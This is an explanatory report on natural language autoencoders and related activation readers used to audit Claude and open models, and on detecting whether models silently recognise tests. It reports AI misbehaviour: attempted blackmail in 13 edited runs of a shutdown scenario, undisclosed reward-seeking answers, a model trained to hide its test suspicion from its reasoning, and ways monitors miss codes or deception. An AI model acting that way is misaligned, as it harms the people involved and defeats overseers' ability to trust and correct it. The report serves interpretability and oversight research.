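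Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026 and used them to investigate Claude models before release. A close match between the rebuilt activation and the original shows that the description contains information about the activation. Researchers disagree about how much evidence it gives that the description is true.

### From activation to text and back

According to Anthropic's announcement, the method uses three copies of one language model. The subject model is left unchanged, the verbalizer writes descriptions of its activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from the descriptions.

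Researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector, using a placeholder token to mark the vector's position. They rescale the activation and put it in that position, as in SelfIE. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a trained affine map converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

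Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 receives snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* puts the number of snippets at about 500,000.
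2. In joint training, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds the activations from them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce its error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and the smaller the reconstructor's error, the higher its reward.

During joint training, a KL divergence penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. The reconstruction goal alone would not keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

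The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

$h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The numerator is the average squared error, and the denominator is the variance, which is the error from always guessing the average. If the error is 0.3 and the variance is 1.0, the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. The FVE is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

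The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount.

For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, joint training took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this about the practical limit, so auditors have to select parts of longer transcripts.

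The descriptions also became more informative during training. The researchers tested this on five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, such as traits of the user that the text implies. Scores rose on all five, although some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all of these tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing stages of training but do not show that an auditor needs an NLA.

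### Hidden codes and invented details

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "sunny" whenever the text is a legal document, and the reconstructor could learn to decode it. The reconstruction score would be high, but the description would mislead a human reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting descriptions and measuring the drop in FVE. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences caused much larger drops, but these changes also remove information. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of hidden codes. Their test works well for codes that depend on exact wording or order. It could miss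 the "sunny" code, since a reconstructor that can process French might decode "ensoleillé" the same way.

Invented details are a more common problem. In one case the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not occur in the text. To study such errors, the researchers ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each verifiable claim. They found three patterns:

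- Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the topic right but named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention.
- Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers checked this over the last ten tokens of each text.
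- Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

False claims were common throughout training, and their rate stayed roughly flat even as the FVE rose. The quality of the writing declined.

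The researchers therefore look for themes in the descriptions and give more weight to repeated claims. A repeated claim can still be wrong, since similar activations at neighbouring positions could produce the same mistake. The statistics cover only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Editing an activation can provide a stronger test, and the reconstructor lets researchers design the edit in words. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

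The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original's result from the edited version's. For example, if the original gave (2, 1) and the edited version gave (1, 3), the difference would be (−1, 2). They then rescaled the difference and added it to the model's activation at the line break.

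This worked about half the time, with results such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts produced odd endings, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The description had captured something that influenced the rhyme, but the edit did not replace one complete plan with another. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

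The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting difference at one token of the prompt. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector of the same kind. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

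### Tracing replies in Russian to the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

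In each of five such transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions frequently named the language that the model would eventually use, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The NLA was therefore unlikely to be naming languages at random.

Because the references appeared before any plausible clue in the text, the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They thought someone might have translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from slight hints. They searched the data and found pairs like this.

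Finding the faulty data is good evidence for the cause because the data existed independently of the NLA. It does not confirm every detail in the descriptions, such as when the model first represented the user as Russian. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave the same transcript to an automated investigator that could use the Jacobian lens at one layer. The lens's top 25 words at the early positions included nothing specifically Russian before "vodka", so the investigator concluded that the model did not yet represent the user as Russian.

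The benchmark marked this answer wrong, but its answer key came from the NLA study. The lens could have missed the representation, or the NLA's description could have been a guess from weak clues. The champagne experiment shows only that the model did not need the word "vodka" to answer in Russian, so it does not rule out either explanation. An auditor could try to settle this by removing the suspected Russian direction at the early positions and checking whether the reply changes.

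### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argued that a successful reconstruction does not show that a description is true. The paper considers an explanation that the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, in which case the second would have no effect on the score.

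Suppose someone replaces that ending with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the reconstructor ignores the ending, the score stays the same. If it responds to the ending, the score depends on whether the new words move the reconstruction closer to the original activation, not on whether they are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated the score as proof, and they acknowledge that their objective doesn't require a faithful description. Their experiments partly answer the objection, because true claims contributed more to reconstruction than false ones, so the score has some connection with truth. But all of those claims were about the input text. The critics also point out that true claims will often be the closest to the activation, so a score that measured only closeness would produce the same pattern.

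The edited descriptions are stronger evidence because they changed what the model did. The wording can therefore identify a part of the activation that affects behavior, but the description may still be wrong about what that part does. In the experiment with even numbers, the edit might have led to more odd answers by changing a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a general tendency to pick certain numbers.

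The researchers also confirmed their main findings with other methods. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual features contribute to an output, supported this explanation. The critics accept such evidence but note it is hardest to get for hidden goals and strategic deception, where auditors need it most.

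They suggest a test that uses the same technique as the rhyme experiment. An auditor edits only the description's claim about the model's reasoning, then runs the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score is not evidence for that claim. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

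*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a related result. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. Human readers get the opposite meaning, but every reconstruction score stays the same, so the scores can't reveal the swap. The warm start and the KL penalty make such a complete swap unlikely.

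Denamganaï also describes an NLA whose warm start trained it to make implausible claims. Its reconstruction score was nearly the same as a standard NLA's, though a judge found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. This is some of the clearest evidence that the score depends little on whether individual claims make sense.

To measure what a reader can learn, Denamganaï used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge model had to rank the true account above the false ones, using either the NLA's description or the transcript. The score is the judge's improvement over a baseline with mismatched evidence, divided by the largest improvement possible. If the baseline were 50% and the judge reached 56%, the score would be 12%, because the judge gained 6 of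 the 50 points available.

| Evidence given to the judge | Gain in telling true accounts from false ones |
|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma | about 25% |
| Transcript | 92–100% |

Finding the right conversation was much easier. On Qwen, methods that used the descriptions or the reconstructor gained 58% to 74%. The descriptions therefore usually captured the topic but seldom the details that separated a true account from a similar false one. Other readouts did not solve this problem. The judge gained 19% with an activation oracle's answer to one general question and at most 7% with the logit lens.

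In all these cases, an auditor could read the transcript instead. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript does not show. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Training the subject model so that a probe can check claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) proposed making the subject model itself easier to check. Dingeto first tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably worsened the reconstruction. Paraphrasing a description did little damage, but hiding its content words lowered the score severely. The reconstructor seemed to rely on the description's general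 topic.

The 2% is the share of claims that the test found to affect the reconstruction, so the other 98% were not necessarily false. The test probably also missed some claims that did affect it. In a control experiment, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto then trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed codes in which false wording helped the reconstruction. Replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one exposed these codes, because the share of coded wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

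An auditor can run the same test on a larger NLA, and it could detect private codes that survive translation. Denamganaï ran a version of this test. A reconstructor from another NLA family worked as well on Qwen's descriptions as the original reconstructor did, which suggests that private codes did not explain Qwen's poor results. On Gemma's descriptions, the original reconstructor worked better.

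Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the subject model during training. They have to predict selected facts from its activations, such as whether certain words occurred in the recent text. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}}$ is the classifiers' error, and $w$ sets how much that error counts. The model can lower the second term by storing the selected facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. An auditor then trains a new probe for the same facts and uses it to check the NLA's claims.

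On Pythia-160M, such a probe distinguished the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96 with RECAP training and 0.82 without it. In a harder test, an adversary replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing the replacements that kept the reconstruction score highest. The probe still reached 0.95 with RECAP, but only 0.51, about chance, without it.

The verbalizer improved less. With RECAP, 44% of the words it reported as being in the text actually appeared there, up from 6%. A probe could now read the facts easily, but the descriptions still conveyed only some of them.

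For 64 selected words, the extra training raised the model's prediction loss by 0.010 nats per token, which was too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Developers have to include the classifiers during training, and without them the benefit faded within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. On words the researchers had not selected, the probe did no better with RECAP (0.66) than without it (0.70).

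The selected facts can also be decodable even if the model doesn't use them. When Dingeto replaced the activations that contained them, the model's behaviour barely changed. An auditor might therefore be able to verify that a password appeared in the text, but not that the model intended to steal it.

### New tests and a better recipe

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in November, designed tests that resemble an audit more closely. They worked with Qwen3-8B and built three main tests:

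- For latent knowledge, the NLA had to reveal a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. The researchers removed texts that gave the answer away.
- For the influence of hints, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. If Qwen chose the marked answer but got the question right without the mark, the hint had influenced it. If it gave the same wrong answer both times, the hint had not.
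- For fabrication, Qwen had to complete office tasks that were impossible because information was missing. The researchers kept cases where it invented a fact or status without admitting it, then checked whether the NLA's descriptions showed signs that the information was made up.

In the latent knowledge test, the researchers worded the questions in 32 ways, and for almost every wording Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The NLA's descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen did not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 answered much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model could have got much of this information without an NLA.

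In the fabrication test, the descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts raised a false alarm. However, the results varied too much between training runs to compare different kinds of NLA.

Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA read one activation from layer 24. They then trained an improved version that received activations from 28 layers, which helped it find secret words and injected concepts that were clearer in earlier layers. It also received a weighted average of activations from earlier positions, which helped it identify when a book was written.

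Training ended with 50 added rounds meant to reduce false claims, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. A score of 5 left the verbalizer's reward unchanged, while a 9 raised it and a 1 lowered it by the same amount. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests except in detecting injected concepts.

Rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described the setting only as probably a university. An auditor who sees fewer false claims should therefore also check that the descriptions are still specific. The scoring ignored claims about the model's inner state because Opus could not check them.

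Together, the three changes improved results on most tests, but not on those involving the influence of hints or the age of blog authors. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's probe found such information in two other models, so in at least those cases the verbalizer failed to express it.

Longer training did not always help. Across 12 training runs, scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs got worse at identifying the period of a book and at describing how Qwen solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may leave out information that matters to an auditor to make room for something that helps the reconstructor more, such as quotations from the text. Developers could test an NLA at several points in training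 and keep the version that does best on the questions they care about.

The researchers also tried to reduce computation by averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging was better than reading single positions for detecting fabrication, where the signal was present throughout the invented passage. It made secret words harder to find because they appeared most clearly at one position, the start of the answer. An auditor could use averages to scan a long transcript for lasting signals, but would still need to read single positions to catch a brief one.

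### A reconstructor that cannot adapt

The oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also turns activations into text and back. It builds on their template lens, which gives a word a direction based on contexts in which the model is about to say it. The researchers first train a reconstructor to produce such directions for whole phrases. They then freeze the reconstructor and train another model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions can be added with positive weights to rebuild an activation.

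Suppose "blackmail him" has the direction (1, 0), "good morning" has the direction (0, 1), and the activation is (2, 0). The oracle's best proposal is "blackmail him", which rebuilds the activation with a weight of 2. In an NLA, the reconstructor could instead learn to turn "good morning" into (2, 0). The oracle lens prevents this because the direction for "good morning" is fixed while the oracle trains.

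On Claude Haiku 4.5, the lens produced phrases that were more informative than single words. On the blackmail transcript from the template lens test, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". Just before the end of a piece of faulty code, it produced the error message the code would cause. When Haiku continued from that point, it wrote the next line of code without mentioning the error.

Such comments appeared mostly at punctuation, line breaks and similar positions. Elsewhere, the phrases usually looked like predictions of the next few words. An auditor should therefore compare the phrases with several continuations of the text before treating them as signs of hidden reasoning.

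The oracle lens explained 31% of the variance in Haiku's activations, after a rescaling that makes every direction vary equally. The figures for NLAs do not use this rescaling, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens's reconstruction as considerably less accurate than an NLA's. They suspect that its descriptions contain fewer invented details, though they have not measured this. The lens also requires fine-tuning two extra models. Its directions come from contexts in which the model is about to output something, so it may miss information that the model uses but is not disposed to put into words. An NLA is trained to rebuild the whole activation, including that information.

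## Finding out whether a model believes it is being tested

Safety testing relies on a model behaving in a test as it would in real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, and the auditor then learns little about what it will do after release. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with an estimated upper bound of 0.92 for people. The evidence that this recognition changes behaviour is less consistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) mentions one experiment in which adding or removing test-related reasoning changed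 how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most a small effect on the answers of open models.

### Why there is no answer key

To score a reader on this question, an auditor would have to know which prompts the model recognized as tests, and nobody knows this for a production model. The source of a prompt is not enough to tell, because real users sometimes try jailbreaks, which the model may mistake for tests, and the model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Asking the model afterwards may make it notice clues that it had missed.

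Most developers have a language model search the written reasoning for statements such as "this is probably a test". This takes little effort and gives the auditor a sentence to quote, but it misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute measured how often two Claude models mentioned a test unprompted and how often they identified one when asked after the interaction. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions was 11.0% for Opus 4.5 and only 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have recognized more tests without mentioning them, or it may have worked out the answer only when asked.

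An auditor who searches a model's output for only one kind of statement about being tested can miss most of the relevant cases. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B wrote in 34.5% of cases that the prompt looked like a test question, and never that the user wanted to test it. On the harmful requests of HarmBench, it wrote in 14% of cases that the user might be testing it, and in 0.5% that the prompt looked like a test question.

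### Removing the suspicion from Claude Sonnet 4.5

One of Anthropic's tests gives the model access to a company's email. The model learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The test is meant to show whether the model will blackmail the executive.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read these emails. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers listed 28 tokens that suggested an artificial situation, including "scenario", "benchmark", "mock" and "simulation". Each had reached the lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of the test. They then removed the J-lens vectors for these tokens at every position, from about layer 38 to layer 92 of 100, and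 ran each version 30 times.

| | Unedited model | Test-related vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

If the edit had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 blackmail attempts occurring in edited runs would be about 1 in 10,000. So the model was using something in these directions. In most of the edited runs, Claude still declined on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognizing the test was only one cause of its good behaviour.

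It is less certain what the edit removed. The fall from 71% to 3% is partly a result of the method, because removing the J-lens vector for "scenario" would make it harder for Claude to write that word whether or not it suspected a test. This does not explain the rise in blackmail, but that rise could have causes other than Claude no longer suspecting a test. Claude may also use the vectors for "fake", "fals" and "sham" to judge whether its own conduct is dishonest, and the vector for "hypoth" to consider consequences before acting. Removing 28 vectors from more than half of the layers could also have made its judgement worse in general.

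An auditor could remove 28 unrelated vectors, with changes of the same size, to estimate the general damage from such edits. The auditor could also give the unedited model convincing evidence that the situation was real. If it then attempted blackmail about as often as the edited model, the loss of suspicion would be the most likely cause.

### Sixteen evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but had not written this down. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens of the model's response and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the language model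 judged that at least one of its descriptions referred to a test.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. Anthropic reports a measured rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never said it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

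These rates depend heavily on the rule that one description out of 50 is enough. Suppose the method wrongly reports awareness at 0.1% of tokens, and that the errors are independent. The share of transcripts with at least one false alarm is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

If 0.5% of tokens produced false alarms, the share would be 22%. The low rate on Claude.ai suggests that in ordinary conversation at most about 0.02% of tokens do. For false alarms alone to produce the 26% on SWE-bench Verified, they would have to be about 30 times as common there. That is possible, because a description of a benchmark problem is more likely to contain words that sound like a test.

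Real coding sessions are a closer comparison. The method flagged 2 of 50 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. The 26% result is stronger evidence because it is above that range.

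The method can also miss a suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than Claude had stated in its reasoning. If a suspicion takes up 1% of a long response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it in about 61% of transcripts, even if the reader makes no mistakes. Sampling was only part of the problem, because the NLA's descriptions did not mention a test even at tokens right next to the written statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare evaluations or conditions, and do not treat a rate of 20% as a 20% chance that the model believes it is in a test.

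### Three ways to move the measurement

Without an answer key, the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when Claude had more or less reason to suspect a test:

1. They compared evaluations with real use, where suspicion should be rarer. The rates were low in real use and higher on most of the evaluations.
2. They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards a test raised the measurement and steering away lowered it.
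3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The Jacobian lens gave similar results on the same transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues computed a score by taking the lens's log-probabilities for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe". The score rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations. Realistic rewriting lowered it on all eleven, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

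The two readers were also compared directly at the start of Claude's turns in a set of auditing transcripts. The NLA method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing suspicion of being tested. The lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. Because the methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that the suspicions are artifacts of the NLA method, but both could be responding to the same superficial feature of the text.

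The two readers sometimes gave different results. In the earlier experiment where a system prompt rewarded even numbers, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was in an alignment evaluation. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which an automated investigator with access only to the lens called weak and ambiguous evidence that Claude was aware of being tested. The benchmark's answer key can't settle which reader was right, because it came from the NLA study.

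### Reading during the test or asking afterwards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an NLA to asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. First, a follow-up question lets the model combine clues from the whole conversation that it had not put together while acting. The NLA receives one activation at a time, so they expect it to be less able to draw new conclusions. Second, a deceptive model could lie in its answer, while the NLA's training rewards it for describing the activation fully.

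The first reason is stronger because the auditor wants to know what influenced the model while it acted. But the researchers present it as speculation and acknowledge that an NLA could infer more than an activation contains. The second reason is weaker because an NLA can get nearly the same reward with implausible statements. In an example from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, such statements accounted for 99.3% of the NLA's text. The two methods fail in different ways, so an auditor gains by using both and investigating where they disagree.

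### A belief or a reaction to the format

The three checks do not fully answer the objection from *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the activations may encode only that a prompt looks artificial. The steering check is less vulnerable to this objection, but adding a direction derived from the announcement of a test could make an NLA write about tests even if the model did not believe it was being tested.

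The rules for judging descriptions also leave room for doubt. The phrase "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a science benchmark, counted as awareness of being tested, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Either could come from a model that had recognized a type of question without concluding anything about why someone was asking it.

Devbunova showed how easily a probe can make this mistake. Researchers usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Devbunova trained one probe this way and a second on data that included tests and real requests in each format. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

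| Prompts | Usual training | Both formats in training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the layout. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe.

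The second probe may also rely on a shortcut, even though it looks much better. Its conversational test items were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, which give a model little reason to suspect a test. Its 100% score on them suggests that it learned what those dialogues sound like. The labels for both probes recorded where each prompt came from, so neither probe shows what Llama had recognized.

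A model can also respond to the format and believe it is being tested at the same time, since a multiple-choice layout is good evidence of a test. An auditor can separate the two by keeping the layout and changing what the model has reason to believe. In the blackmail experiment, the test-related directions affected Claude's decisions, which one would not expect if they only recorded the layout. The 16 evaluations include no comparable evidence that a suspicion changed what Claude did.

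### A model that marks its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that supplies the missing answer key. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning:

1. GPT-4.1 wrote 164,470 documents about an invented company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the symbol when they believe they are in an evaluation. The team trained Qwen on these documents.
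2. Qwen now used the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether to do so. The team collected runs in which it had marked test questions and left real conversations unmarked, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, edited all mention of tests and markers out of the reasoning.
3. Qwen learned to imitate 5,000 of the edited runs. It then trained on 31,644 pairs to prefer an edited run to an unedited one. In half of the pairs, the unedited run also had the wrong marking.

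Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of sampled reasoning containing a statement that the prompt looked like a test question fell from 10.1% to 3.4%. The share containing a statement that the user was testing the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.

The next table shows how often the model used the marker. Every system prompt included a statement that the model belonged to the X100 series, and the prompts for the last three columns also included a sentence about the situation.

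| Prompts | Nothing added | "Undergoing evaluation" | "Deployed for a customer" | "Not being evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Simulated office scenarios, including blackmail | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

In the last column, the exam questions stayed the same but the marker almost disappeared, which shows that it depends on more than layout. The model may still have been following the sentence in the system prompt without believing it. A deployed model can also be tested, which may be why the sentence about a customer had so little effect.

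The marker tracks recognition of test questions much better than suspicion that the user is testing the model. The trained model used the marker on 72.4% of prompts that the original Qwen had written looked like test questions, compared with 16.5% of other prompts. It used the marker on only 10.6% of prompts where the original had suspected the user of testing it, compared with 23.7% of the rest. It almost never marked the office scenarios, even when told that it was in an evaluation, although those are the tests where auditors most want to detect suspicion.

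### How the readers scored

The team tried 10 probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle. Each of these readers had to predict whether the model would use the marker, using only activations from before the marker appeared. The team built every reader on the original Qwen, so none had learned what the marker meant.

The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each reader, as the median over four sets of prompts. Guessing gives 0.5.

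| Where the activation came from | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Just before the reasoning | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Four tokens into the answer | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

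All three did best just before the reasoning began. They were close to chance halfway through it, so an auditor who sampled random positions would mostly have found nothing. The scores from the answer are tentative because they exclude every run in which the marker had already appeared.

Even the best position gave uneven results across the four sets:

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
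|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH reasoning questions | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last two sets contain harmful requests, many with added hints of a test. On Triggers, no reader's results were distinguishable from guessing. The high scores on BBH mean little, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.97.

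A comparison with unrelated directions weakens the probe's result further. The team put 12 neutral directions through the same procedure, and the 95th percentile of their scores just before the reasoning was 0.69, higher than the best probe's 0.66. The oracle scored 0.63, only slightly better than the 0.58 the same model scored without oracle training when given the same choice of 18 questions.

The lens did best when the researchers used a long word list and subtracted the score for terms such as "customer" and "real" from the score for terms such as "exam" and "benchmark". They picked this version for its results on these same prompts, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The simple score based on "fictional" and "simulation", which had agreed well with the NLA on Claude, reached only 0.53. Those words suit a staged blackmail plot better than an exam question, so an auditor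 has to match the word list to the kind of test.

One of the probes used a direction computed from 16 pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Just before the reasoning, it predicted the marker no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. But steering the model with this direction raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way cut the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. A direction can therefore change whether a model treats a prompt as a test even if a probe can't use it to detect whether the model already does.

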